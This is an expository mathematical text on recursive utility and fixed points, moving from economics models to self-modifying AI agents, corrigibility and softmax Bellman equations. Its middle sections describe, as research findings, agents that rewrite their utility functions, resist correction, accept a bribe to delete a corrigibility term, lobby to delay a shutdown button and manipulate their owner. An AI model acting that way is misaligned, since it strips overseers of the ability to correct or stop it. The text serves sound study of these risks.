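When utility is consumption multiplied by a function of the current state, the method gives both a least and a greatest solution between fixed bounds, and order concavity makes them equal. In the example with constant consumption and p = −1, we can use 0.5c and 10c as the bounds. Applying the operator once raises 0.5c to about 0.53c and lowers 10c to about 5.3c. Applying it repeatedly from the lower bound gives values that rise to the least solution in this range, and from the upper bound, values that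 fall to the greatest. Both limits are c, and the lower bound excludes 0 from the range.

Montrucchio and Stanca apply their conditions to a standard model in which consumption each year either grows by 5.4 percent or falls by 1.6 percent, with γ = 0.95. For risk aversion up to 10, utility exists and is unique at every elasticity of 0.1 or more except 1, which they treat separately. But fairly small changes to the growth factors can leave the model without a solution. With risk aversion near 10, raising both factors by 5 percent leaves no solution for elasticities above about 9.7, and lowering them by 3 percent leaves none for elasticities between 0.1 and about 0.2.

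### Gains and losses

Some models in finance assume that investors feel the gain or loss on each risky asset separately from the consumption it will pay for. Guo and He study what happens when this feeling, L, enters the recursion:

V = [(1 − γ)cᵖ + γ(m(V′) + L)ᵖ]^(1/p)

If L is never negative, there are finitely many states and a growth condition like Λ < 1 holds, there is exactly one positive solution. Negative feelings can destroy this result. Suppose consumption is always 1, p = −1, γ = 0.9, and L is always −0.025. The equation is then

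1/V = 0.1 + 0.9/(V − 0.025)

and it has two solutions, 0.625 and 0.4. Iteration from any value above 0.4 leads to 0.625. From below 0.4, the values fall until future utility no longer covers the loss and the formula breaks down. If L is −0.03, there is no solution at all. The two solutions approach each other as the loss grows, and they merge and vanish at a loss of about 0.026.

Guo and He show that with one state and an elasticity of at most 1, a negative L gives either two solutions or none, except in the borderline case where the two merge into one. If the elasticity is above 1, a small enough loss leaves a single solution. With p = 1/2 and the other numbers unchanged, the loss has to be below 0.01.

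Which solution we choose can change what the investor does. Suppose she could instead consume 0.5 forever without any losses, which has a utility of 0.5. She keeps the risky asset if its utility is 0.625 and gives it up if its utility is 0.4. The equation allows both values, so it does not determine her decision. Guo and He note that applications often combine a negative L with an elasticity below 1, and advise economists to use the model cautiously.

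### Caring about several later selves

In the models so far, each period's utility depends directly on the next period's utility but not on any later one. *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici 2017) studies generations that care directly about every later generation. Their concern is "pure", meaning that they care about later generations' total utility, which includes those generations' own concern for others, and not just their consumption. The same mathematics applies to one person's concern for her later selves.

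A linear rule shows how strong such concern can be. This is a simplified illustration, since in Galperti and Strulovici's theory the weight on one generation's consumption generally depends on what other generations consume. Let u be the worth of a generation's own consumption, and let

Uₜ = uₜ + a₁Uₜ₊₁ + a₂Uₜ₊₂ + ...

with non-negative weights. If we change all later utilities by at most d, Uₜ changes by at most d times the sum of the weights. If this sum is below 1, the operator is a contraction, and bounded values of u give exactly one bounded solution. The table shows what happens when every generation's consumption is worth 1 and each weight is half the one before.

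| Weights on later utilities | Sum | Constant solution | Implied weights on later consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, ... | 0.8 | 5 | 0.4, 0.36, 0.324, ... |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, ... | 1 | none | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ... |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.15, ... | 1.2 | −5 | 0.6, 0.66, 0.726, ... |

The implied weights fall more slowly than the direct ones because each generation cares about later ones both directly and through the generations in between. In the first row, consumption two generations ahead counts 0.2 directly and another 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through the generation in between. When the direct weights sum to 1 or more, the sum of the implied weights is infinite. The −5 in the last row solves the equation, but it would mean that generations who consume well and care about each other are miserable. It arises in the same way as the solution −10 of v = 1 + 1.1v.

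Even when the definition works, the generations disagree about how much to save. In the first row, the present generation weights the consumption of the next two almost equally, at 0.4 and 0.36. The next generation weights its own consumption at 1 and its successor's at 0.4, so it will want to save less than the present one would like. In Galperti and Strulovici's *Intergenerational Pure Altruism*, the preferences are therefore those that the present generation would reveal if it could commit to a whole path of consumption.

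The limit of 1 applies to the linear rule. More generally, the important quantity is how much an extra unit of later utility adds to current utility. If a generation cares only about the next one, and concern grows with the square root of its utility, then U = u + 2√U has a finite constant solution for every positive u, about 5.8 when u = 1. But if u = 0, meaning that consumption provides no utility, both 0 and 4 are solutions. When U = 4, each generation's utility comes entirely from its concern for the next generation, whose utility is also 4.

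Galperti and Strulovici avoid part of this difficulty by starting, as Koopmans did, from preferences over streams of consumption. Standard axioms guarantee that a utility function represents those preferences, so its existence does not depend on a recursive definition.

### What economists make of a second solution

The usual explanation for the solution at zero, and for utilities that drift away from constant consumption, is that the set of candidates was too large. Bloise and Vailakis (2017), in *Convex Dynamic Programming with (Bounded) Recursive Utility*, report that contraction arguments fail even for traditional aggregators, but that the Bellman equation still has a single solution when an interior policy (roughly, one that keeps consumption away from zero) is feasible. On this view, the extra solutions arise at the boundary of the problem, and a careful choice of domain removes them.

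That does not help with the investor who has utilities of 0.4 and 0.625, because both are positive, constant and comparable with consumption. Guo and He attribute the problem to the aggregator and propose a different model of gains and losses.

Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024), in *Do Not Blame Bellman*, accept the indeterminacy. They prove that a choice problem has several values only because several utility functions fit the same aggregator, and that the equation for the best choice adds no further ambiguity. They regard each value as legitimate but, since uniqueness fails in general, argue for giving the greatest solution a privileged position.

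In the examples above, this rule would choose c over 0 and 0.625 over 0.4. But it can be applied only after the domain has been settled. With constant consumption and p = 1/2, the date-dependent solutions increase without limit as A increases, so there is no greatest solution to choose unless the domain excludes them.

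## Agents that can change their own utility function

Most of the recursions so far tie later values to something else, such as a reward, a safety margin or consumption. Suppose a designer leaves this out and tells an agent only to maximise its own later estimate of how well things are going. If V(t) is the estimate at step t, then

V(t) = E[V(t + 1)]

Every constant solves this equation. Unrolling it never produces a reward, only a later estimate, so no fact about the world can rule out a solution. The equation still has more than one solution if the agent takes the best action at each step. In chess, the highest probability with which the agent can win is a solution, but so is the highest probability with which it can lose. With a discount factor of 0.9, the only bounded solution would be 0, which would make every action equally good.

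In a real machine, the estimate is a number in memory, and the agent may be able to overwrite it. The objective then has a definite meaning, but the wrong one. If the memory cell can hold any number up to 100, the best action is to write 100 in it, because the objective doesn't compare the number with anything else.

Adding rewards back doesn't solve the problem if the agent can change how it scores them. The people in the last section also cared about their later utility but could not rewrite its formula. An agent that can rewrite the formula has to score the future with either its present utility function or a later one.

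### Three value functions

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that chooses, at each step, both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives each history a score from 0 to 1, and the agent discounts later scores by γ.

Let u be the agent's present utility function and π its present policy. Let u⁺ be the function it selects and π⁺ the policy it will follow as a result. If h′ is the history after the next action and percept, an action can have three different values:

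- Hedonistic: E[u⁺(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: E[u(h′) + γVᵤ(h′, π)]
- Realistic: E[u(h′) + γVᵤ(h′, π⁺)]

The hedonistic agent scores each step with whatever utility function it will have by then. The other two score every later step with their current utility function, u. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, while the realistic agent takes into account that a new utility function will change its behaviour.

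Since scores are bounded and γ is below 1, each recursion has exactly one bounded solution, which Everitt and colleagues show equals a discounted sum. The difficulty is that the three recursions are similar but describe different objectives, as do the two definitions of AIXI's value.

In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent scores an average of 0.6 per step while it tries to win. Under the new function, every move is equally good, so the agent plays carelessly and scores 0.1 per step by the original function. Its next move is the same whether or not it accepts the change.

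| Agent | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | accepts |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | refuses |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whatever it does. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the next move and 0.1 for each of the nine moves after that, for a total of 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5. Any of the three would actually get 1.5 by the original standard after accepting.

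Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. For a hedonistic agent, always selecting the function that returns 1 is optimal, whatever else the agent does and even if it foresees how its behaviour will change. They suggest that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep collecting its score, and could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

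An ignorant agent's value function assigns the same value whether or not the agent changes itself, so an optimal policy may include any change or none. The agent could damage its own circuits without seeing a reason not to.

If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step. If a new policy did worse after some possible percept, selecting it would have a lower value than keeping the original policy, so an agent that has chosen optimally so far would not select it. The result covers only histories the agent can reach.

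A realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster. Designers could instead write a utility function that penalises all self-modification, but they would then need a way to exempt the useful changes.

The theorem applies to changes to the utility function, not to changes to its inputs. If the original function is based on the reward that the chess program reports, the agent may still tamper with the program.

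### Hibbard's earlier proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that a suitably defined agent will not modify itself. In his model, a policy π responds to a history h with an action a′ and a policy π′ for the next step. Its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γv(π′, ha′)

where the value after an action is an average over the possible observations. The same u applies at every level of the recursion, so this is a realistic value function. The agent π* always picks the action and next policy with the highest value.

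Suppose that, after some history, π* could do strictly better by taking an action a′ and switching to another policy π′. Then π′ must have a higher value than π* after at least one observation that could follow a′. The utility of the history up to and including that observation is the same for both policies, so π′ must next pick a more valuable pair of action and policy than π* does. But π* picks the most valuable pair by definition, so the switch cannot be an improvement.

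The proof has three assumptions:

- The discount factor is constant.
- The environment cannot read or alter the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) adds that the agent must have enough computing power to calculate these values.

Hibbard's statement depends heavily on the third assumption, that an agent changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that the statement is true even of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent never expects a strict improvement from changing itself, so it never does, but without this rule it might change into anything. Everitt and colleagues' own theorem doesn't depend on the rule, because it covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.

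A model of this kind also has to avoid a circular definition. A policy is a function from histories to actions, but actions now include the choice of a policy. Not every policy can be available as an action, because there are always more policies than actions. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent select only policies that have names, where a name could be a computer program. Some policies have no name, but Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

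### A price for changing

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates an agent whose reward function is part of the world, where the agent or something else can alter it. If w is the complete state of the world, including the reward function that the agent has at that moment, the value is

V(r, w) = E[r(w, w′) + γV(r, w′)]

The agent in state w acts on the reward function it has there, which may differ from r. But r stays fixed throughout the recursion, so the present agent uses r, its own reward function, to evaluate everything its successors do.

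In the simulations, the agent runs a car factory and predicts the future perfectly. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button to stop the production of petrol cars, and from then on the reward for each petrol car is −2. The reward function also contains a correction term that removes the agent's reason to delay the button press.

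In one test, the agent could change the reward it gets for electric cars before the button press. It was indifferent to a new reward of 0.5 or 1.5, because it would still build petrol cars with either. It declined a reward of 2 or more, which could have led its successor to build electric cars too early. This behavior matches the theorem about realistic agents.

In another test, a creature that Holtman calls the Bribal Cat offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted the correction term. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. Its successor, which no longer had the correction term, then used part of the factory's capacity to lobby for a later button press. In some versions, the agent foresaw the deal and began lobbying before it accepted, so that its successor would start in a position that scored better by the original standard.

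The agent made no mistake by its original reward function, because the extra cars were worth more than it would lose through the successor's different behaviour. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues excludes such bribes because it assumes that an agent's modifications to itself cannot affect what it observes. Hibbard's second assumption also excludes them, since the Cat has to know the agent's program. Using a fixed standard therefore keeps the agent from making changes that are bad by it, but does not guarantee that the agent will keep that standard.

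Holtman also tried a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. The agent then refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006, as we would expect, since 5,000 cars at 2 each offset the penalty.

A large penalty also creates problems. An agent in a more realistic world might use much of its resources to protect its reward function from unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes. It would also be easy to blackmail. If an attacker threatens to alter the reward function unless the agent hands over two petrol cars, the agent loses 4 by complying. Ignoring other effects, it should comply if the threat has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being carried out.

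Some changes to an agent's reward function are impossible to prevent, however value is defined. Holtman gives the example of an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function.

### Small errors that grow

The results so far assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this assumption for realistic agents. Suppose the agent's plan is worth at most ε less than the best plan, as seen from the first step. They prove that the expected loss at step t, compared with going back to the initial policy, can be as large as about

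min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The second entry is the most that an agent can lose, because it is the highest possible value.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.74 at step 20 and 10 at step 45, when the agent may lose everything. Suppose it acts perfectly for 44 steps and then turns into an agent that always does the worst thing possible. The loss is 10 measured from step 45, but measured from the first step it is 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error of 0.1.

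Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With γ = 0.5 and the same ε, the agent may lose everything by step 6.

Errors in what the agent knows or wants do not build up in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. It still chooses the best action according to its slightly wrong utility function, so it has no reason to replace that function with a worse one. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for agents with inaccurate beliefs or a discount factor that is too low.

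These are worst cases in a model that lets the agent make any change to itself at any time. Whether the decline matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the designers care less about the distant future, the total loss is at most ε. If they introduced the discount factor only to make the calculation manageable, the agent may fail to achieve most of what they wanted.

Limited evidence can also cause errors. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that revise their own learning methods after seeing a finite amount of data. An agent that keeps whichever revision scores best on this data can overfit, meaning that it learns chance patterns that will not recur. According to the paper, the agent's continued ability to learn can be guaranteed in general only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the models it can reach through its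 revisions.

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes higher-level goals that keep an agent's other goals stable or limit how fast they change. For stability, it applies the contraction mapping theorem to sets of goals instead of value functions, so that repeated revision leads to a single set of goals.

Suppose each revision moves the weight an agent puts on safety halfway towards 0.8. Starting from 0.2, the weight becomes 0.5, then 0.65, then about 0.73. Starting from 1, it falls towards 0.8. The final weight depends only on the rule for revising goals, not on the agent's original goals. Designers who use such a rule would need to check which goals it leads to, since it will replace the original goals unless they are already its fixed point.

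### Accepting correction

People could repair an agent's goals from outside, but a realistic agent has a reason to stop them. In the chess example, keeping the original utility function is worth 6 to the agent and losing it is worth 1.5. The agent would therefore give up anything worth less than 4.5 to stop its designers from making that change, even if the original function was a mistake. A fixed standard gives the objective a determinate meaning, but an agent that judges by it will usually count a correction as a loss.

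Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention two related ones. If the agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, a realistic agent will have an incentive to stop learning. It may also remove any part of its program that makes it explore, since exploration typically lowers expected utility in the short run.

Whether an agent has an incentive to learn depends on how its designers write the learning into the objective. Suppose an assistant assigns a 60 percent chance to its owner wanting tea and 40 percent to her wanting coffee, and it can ask her without penalty. If its present function scores tea at 0.6 and coffee at 0.4, and her answer would replace this function, asking has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 under the present function. Serving tea without asking scores 0.6, so the assistant doesn't ask.

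The designers could instead use one function of the whole history, which gives a score of 1 for serving the drink the owner requested. Asking the owner is then worth 1, and serving tea without asking is still worth 0.6. The function never changes, although the score it gives for serving coffee depends on what the owner says.

Daniel Dewey proposed a general version in which the agent weights several possible utility functions by their probability given the history. As Hibbard notes, the weighted average is itself a single utility function that does not change, so the agent can learn and still score the future by a fixed standard.

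However, Holtman warns that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into giving it instructions that are easier to satisfy. For example, if tea were easier to make than coffee, the assistant might try to persuade its owner to ask for tea.

His own remedy is the correction term. Without it, the agent in the factory lobbied for a later button press whenever it had any power to do so. The term adds a one-time reward at the moment of the press, equal to

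value if the button were never pressed − value of acting well after the press

Suppose the factory runs forever with γ = 0.9 and makes ten cars per step. Petrol cars are then worth 20 per step, or 200 in total, and electric cars are worth 100 in total. The correction is 100, so the agent gets 200 whether or not anyone presses the button. In the simulations, the agent with this correction stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power shown, and people pressed the button after six steps, as they would have without its interference.

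The reward function now refers to two values, but it is not circular. Both values belong to agents with simpler reward functions that do not contain the correction term, so no chain of references leads back to the full reward function.

The correction also has side effects, because until the button press the agent plans as if there would never be one:

- In one simulation, the agent spent its last step before the press building a better production line for petrol cars, which it never used.
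- In another, it could have given up one car to save its ability to build electric cars. It did not, and later it could produce nothing.
- When pressing or disabling the button also raised production by 1 percent, the agent was willing to do either.

Holtman solves the second problem by adding a penalty if the agent can no longer do reasonably well after a button press. For the third, he recommends making the button hard for the agent to reach.

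With these additions, he proves that the agent behaves as intended in a broad range of possible worlds, not just in the simulated factory. The proof assumes that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged. This assumption excludes the Cat, which succeeds by making it more rewarding to delete the correction term. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises a similar concern about agents that modify how they learn. If an agent's changes to itself improve its performance but make it resistant to later updates, people can still give it feedback, though the feedback no longer has any effect.

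## Softmax choice and learned estimates: recursions that may have several solutions

With bounded rewards, discounting guarantees exactly one bounded solution when an agent follows a fixed policy or always takes the best action. This guarantee can fail when the agent only tends to take better actions, or when its estimates have to fit a formula with few parameters. The operator may then be neither monotone nor a contraction, in which case the Knaster–Tarski theorem and Banach's theorem don't apply.

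### Brouwer's theorem

Brouwer's fixed point theorem still covers many of these operators. It states that a continuous map from a set to itself has at least one fixed point if the set is non-empty, finite-dimensional, closed, bounded and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees that reflective oracles exist, extends this result to maps that permit several outputs for the same input.

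In one dimension the proof is short. If f is continuous and maps the numbers from 0 to 1 into themselves, then f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1. Since f(x) − x is also continuous, it must equal 0 at some x between them, inclusive, and at that point f(x) = x.

The theorem gives no information about the number of fixed points, and it applies even to f(x) = x, where every point is fixed. It also gives no method for finding one, since iterating f(x) = 1 − x from 0 alternates between 0 and 1 and never reaches the fixed point, 1/2. The set must include its boundary. For example, the map x/2 takes the numbers above 0 and up to 1 into themselves, but its only fixed point, 0, is not in that set.

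### Softmax choice

An agent that uses Boltzmann softmax takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βq), where q is the action's estimated value. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the action with the highest q. Researchers use the rule to make learning programs try different actions and to model people who sometimes make mistakes. Under this rule, the value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the probability of each action.

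Suppose β = 1 and two actions have estimated values of 10 and 7. The agent takes the worse action 4.7 percent of the time, and the average estimated value of its choices is 9.86. If the estimate for the worse action rises to 9, the agent takes it 26.9 percent of the time, and the average falls to 9.73. Raising one estimate lowered the average because the agent chose the worse action more often, so the operator is not monotone.

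The averaging step can also enlarge differences between two sets of action values. If the actions are worth 2 and 0, the average is 1.76. Raising the 2 to 3 raises the average to 2.86, an increase of 1.10, because the better action gains both value and probability. A discount factor of 0.98 reduces this increase to 1.07, still more than the original change of 1. With two actions, the averaging step can enlarge the largest gap by a factor of up to about 1.2, so a discount factor below about 0.83 still guarantees a single solution.

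With finitely many states and actions, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one solution at any discount factor below 1. The theorem applies because the operator is continuous and maps a closed, bounded box of value functions into itself. Values stay in the box because an average never lies outside the range of the numbers being averaged.

An agent that can keep trying for a goal shows how several solutions arise. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, and after a failure the agent can try again or give up. Success is worth 1, giving up is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent never gives up, an attempt is worth about 0.50. For a softmax agent with β = 20, the value q of an attempt satisfies

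q = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × p q, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−20q))

Here p is the probability that the agent makes another attempt when it has the choice. The equation has three solutions.

| Value of an attempt | Chance of trying each time | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 63% | 1.7% |
| 0.149 | 95% | 17% |
| 0.501 | 99.996% | 99.6% |

An agent that is likely to give up soon gains little from one more attempt, which makes it likely to give up soon. An agent that will almost certainly persist gains much more from each attempt, so it persists. The agent with one attempt at a goal also had a range of solutions, but most of them were not the value of any policy. Here each solution is the correct value of the policy it produces, so comparing it with that policy's expected reward does not rule it out.

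Iteration from any value below the middle solution leads to the lowest one, and iteration from any value above it leads to the highest. Only a low solution exists if β is below about 13, and only a high one if β is above about 30.

In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2017) gave what they believe is the first published decision problem with two fixed points under softmax. The problem has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98, and it has both fixed points for a range of β. At β = 16.55 they ran SARSA, a learning algorithm. It moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the agent's next action. The estimates never settled, because random variation in the data kept moving them from one fixed point to the other. Even with a perfect model of the problem, iteration between the two points was extremely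 slow.

Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, proved that the iterates remain within a certain distance of the optimal values even if they never converge. The bound can be too loose to be useful. For two actions, β = 20 and a discount factor of 0.99, it allows an error of about 4.5, while every value in the example above lies between 0 and 1.

In practice, softmax can still work well. Song and colleagues trained neural networks on six Atari games and replaced the maximum in the learning target with a softmax average. With the best of three settings for β, the average score was higher than with the maximum in all six games. They attribute part of the gain to a flaw in the maximum, which tends to select estimates that are too high by chance.

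### Mellowmax

Asadi and Littman propose a different average, which they call mellowmax:

mm(x₁, ..., xₙ) = (1/ω) ln[(e^(ωx₁) + ... + e^(ωxₙ))/n]

Mellowmax approaches the ordinary average of its inputs as ω approaches 0, and their maximum as ω grows. It never falls when an input rises. For example, with ω = 1, the mellowmax of 10 and 7 is 9.36, and raising the 7 to 9 increases it to 9.62.

Mellowmax also never enlarges a difference between two sets of values. If no xᵢ exceeds yᵢ by more than d, each term e^(ωxᵢ) is at most e^(ωd) times e^(ωyᵢ), and the same bound holds for the sums. Taking logarithms and dividing by ω then shows that mm(x) exceeds mm(y) by at most d. With a discount factor below 1, the mellowmax Bellman operator is therefore a contraction and has exactly one fixed point for every ω above 0. In the problem where softmax had two fixed points, iteration with mellowmax converged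 quickly to a single one.

A unique solution may still be far from the best value. For the agent that can keep trying, the value of an attempt under mellowmax is 0.02 at ω = 20, 0.16 at ω = 100 and 0.47 at ω = 1,000, compared with 0.50 for an agent that never gives up.

Mellowmax gives a value but no probabilities for the actions. To obtain them, Asadi and Littman take the most random policy whose average value equals the mellowmax value. This is a softmax policy with a β that is recalculated for each state from the current estimates.

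### An objective built on human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) also uses softmax choice, in a proposed objective for AI systems. A robot tries to increase people's power, measured roughly by how many different goals each person could reach. The robot forms no beliefs about what people actually want. A goal is a set of states, and a person's value for a goal is her discounted chance of reaching one of them.

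Nine equations define the objective, and they refer to each other.

| Equation | Quantity | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person's estimate of an action, for a given goal | The chance of reaching the goal if other people act as she expects and the robot takes the worst action it has not ruled out |
| 2 | Her behaviour | A mixture of habit and softmax choice based on (1) |
| 3 | Her estimate of a state | The average of (1) under (2) |
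| 4 | The robot's estimate of an action | The expected discounted value of (9) in the next state, averaged over people's possible goals |
| 5 | The robot's behaviour | A softened choice based on (4) |
| 6 | A person's actual chance of reaching each goal | The behaviour in (2) and (5) |
| 7 | The effective number of goals she can reach | The sum of the chances in (6), each raised to a power above 1 |
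| 8 | The robot's reward | The numbers in (7), with most weight on the least powerful people |
| 9 | The robot's long-term value | The reward in (8) plus the average of (4) under (5) |

The power in equation 7 makes reliable options count for more. If the power is 2, two goals that a person can reach with certainty count as 2 in total, while four goals that she can reach half the time each count as 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

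Equation 8 sums 1/X over all people, where X is the number from equation 7, and a higher sum means a lower reward. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option, her term alone is 1, so no gain for the other person can make up for the loss.

Equations 1 to 3 refer only to each other. Heitzig and Potham designed them this way so that the robot can predict people's behaviour before it chooses its own. Equations 4 to 9 form a larger loop in which the robot's behaviour affects people's chances, those chances determine the robot's reward, and the reward determines its behaviour.

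If the world can never return to an earlier state, the recursion is well-founded, and calculating backwards from the final states gives exactly one solution for all nine equations.

### When the world can return to an earlier state

For a finite world with cycles, Heitzig and Potham use Brouwer's theorem to show that equations 1 to 3 have a solution. They warn that the solution may not be unique unless the β that describes people's choices is small enough.

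The agent that can try again or give up is an example. Suppose it is a person without fixed habits and the robot has no choice to make. Equations 1 to 3 then reduce to the equation above. At β = 20, the robot can consistently predict either a 1.7 percent or a 99.6 percent probability that she will succeed. With an exponent of 2, the goal adds about 0.0003 to her total in the first case and about 0.25 in the second. An immediate one-in-ten chance of success would add 0.01, so if the robot could offer her that instead, the equations would not determine which option gives her more power.

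Even the existence proof for equations 4 to 9 has a gap. The formulas are undefined if a person has no chance of reaching any goal or if the robot's estimate of an action is exactly 0. The set on which they are defined therefore lacks part of its boundary, as in the example of x/2. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a small constant to both quantities before taking powers. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a solution, but to slightly different equations.

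The gap closes without this change if no robot policy can make either quantity zero. Heitzig and Potham do not give the argument, but it needs only their equations. With people's behaviour taken as given, the robot's policy is the only unknown. A policy determines people's chances, which determine the rewards and the long-term values, and these determine a new policy. Each step is continuous, and the possible policies form a closed, bounded and convex set. By Brouwer's theorem, these steps return at least one policy unchanged.

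Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether the robot's equations have only one solution. They note that the operator is not a contraction, but because the solution is unique in worlds without cycles, they think it might be unique in general. This is weak evidence, because the equations for people's behaviour also have only one solution in worlds without cycles, but have three in the example above.

A simplified case suggests that the robot's equations can also have several solutions. Suppose its reward is −1 per step in a good room and −10 per step in a bad one. In the good room, it can either stay or permanently move everyone to the bad room. The rewards are fixed here, but in the full equations they would depend on the robot's policy.

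The robot takes each action with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is its estimate of the action's value, which is negative. With β = 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the settings Heitzig and Potham use in an experiment, the value of being in the good room can be about −101, −318 or −981. At −101 the robot moves people to the bad room about once in 100,000 steps, but at −981 it does so 48 percent of the time, because the good room is then worth hardly more than the bad one.

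Heitzig and Potham conjecture that one solution can still be singled out. At β = 0 the robot acts at random, so its policy is fixed and its equations have one solution. They expect that following this solution continuously as β increases for both the robot and people leads to a unique "principal" solution.

In both examples, this method picks the solution closest to random behaviour. At β = 20 the person has a 1.7 percent chance of success, and at β = 5 the robot moves people to the bad room 48 percent of the time. For the person, the low solution merges with the middle one near β = 30 and both disappear, so her predicted chance of success jumps from about 4 percent to almost 100 percent. Past this turning point, the curve of solutions leads back to lower values of β and passes β = 20 twice more. The conjecture therefore needs a rule for turning points, such as taking the first solution the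 curve reaches.

Heitzig and Potham simulated a robot and a person on a small grid, where a locked door blocked the person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The runs do not show whether other solutions exist. In each run, β rose from 1 to 5 during training, so the robot always started from fairly random behaviour.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised objective from axioms. They assume a finite world without cycles and take the model of human behaviour as given, so the question of uniqueness does not arise in their general theory. They do not return to the conjecture.

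Some of their examples contain loops, but the behaviour inside the loop is fixed. In one, a person orders the robot to do A or B and chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time. The robot can ask her to confirm the order, and if her answers differ, the process starts again. Since her error rate does not depend on any value, the equation for her discounted chance of getting what she wants is linear and has one solution. With a discount factor of 0.99, that chance is 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 with one request and 0.958 with two, so the robot would most likely ask once.

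### Values that have to fit a formula

A large problem has too many states for a program to store a separate value for each. The program may instead describe each state and action by a few numbers, called features, and estimate the value as a weighted sum of the features. It then has to learn only the weights θ.

Applying the Bellman operator to such estimates usually gives values that no choice of θ can reproduce. The program then replaces them with the closest values that some θ can produce, measuring closeness by squared error weighted by how often each state and action appears in the data. Estimates that these two steps leave unchanged solve the projected Bellman equation. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) states that this equation may have no solution or more than one, even with a discount factor below 1.

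The Bellman operator shrinks the largest gap between two candidates. The replacement step does not increase their weighted squared distance, but it can increase the largest gap, so the two steps together may not be a contraction.

Consider one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state, with a discount factor of 0.9. The features are 1 and 2, so the estimates are θ for the first action and 2θ for the second. If 90 percent of the data come from the first action and the rewards are r₁ and r₂, the projected equation is

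1.3θ = 0.9r₁ + 0.2r₂ + 0.99 max(θ, 2θ)

| Rewards | True values | Solutions for θ | Estimated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| | | −2.19 | −2.19 and −4.39 |
| −1 and −1 | −10 and −10 | 1.62 | 1.62 and 3.24 |
| | | −3.55 | −3.55 and −7.10 |
| 1 and 1 | 10 and 10 | none | none |

In the first case, the formula can represent the true values exactly, and they solve the equation. But θ = −2.19 also solves it and reverses the agent's preference. A greedy agent would then take the first action forever, for a total of −8 instead of 2. The program keeps the true values only if it starts at exactly θ = 1. From any lower θ, iteration leads to the wrong solution, and from any higher θ, the estimates grow without limit.

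When both rewards are −1, one solution gives both actions a positive value, although the agent can never receive a positive reward. When both are 1, there is no solution, and the estimates keep increasing with each iteration.

### Conditions for a single solution

The problem disappears if each state-action pair has its own parameter and every pair appears in the data. The replacement step then changes nothing, and the ordinary discounting argument applies.

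For other cases, Lee and Lim give a test based on the joint spectral radius. Each greedy policy has a matrix that describes how one averaged learning step changes an error in θ. The joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth rate of products of these matrices, taken in any order. If it is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution and the averaged learning process converges to it. In the example, with a step size of α, the matrices are the single numbers 1 − 0.31α and 1 + 0.68α. The second is above 1, so the test fails.

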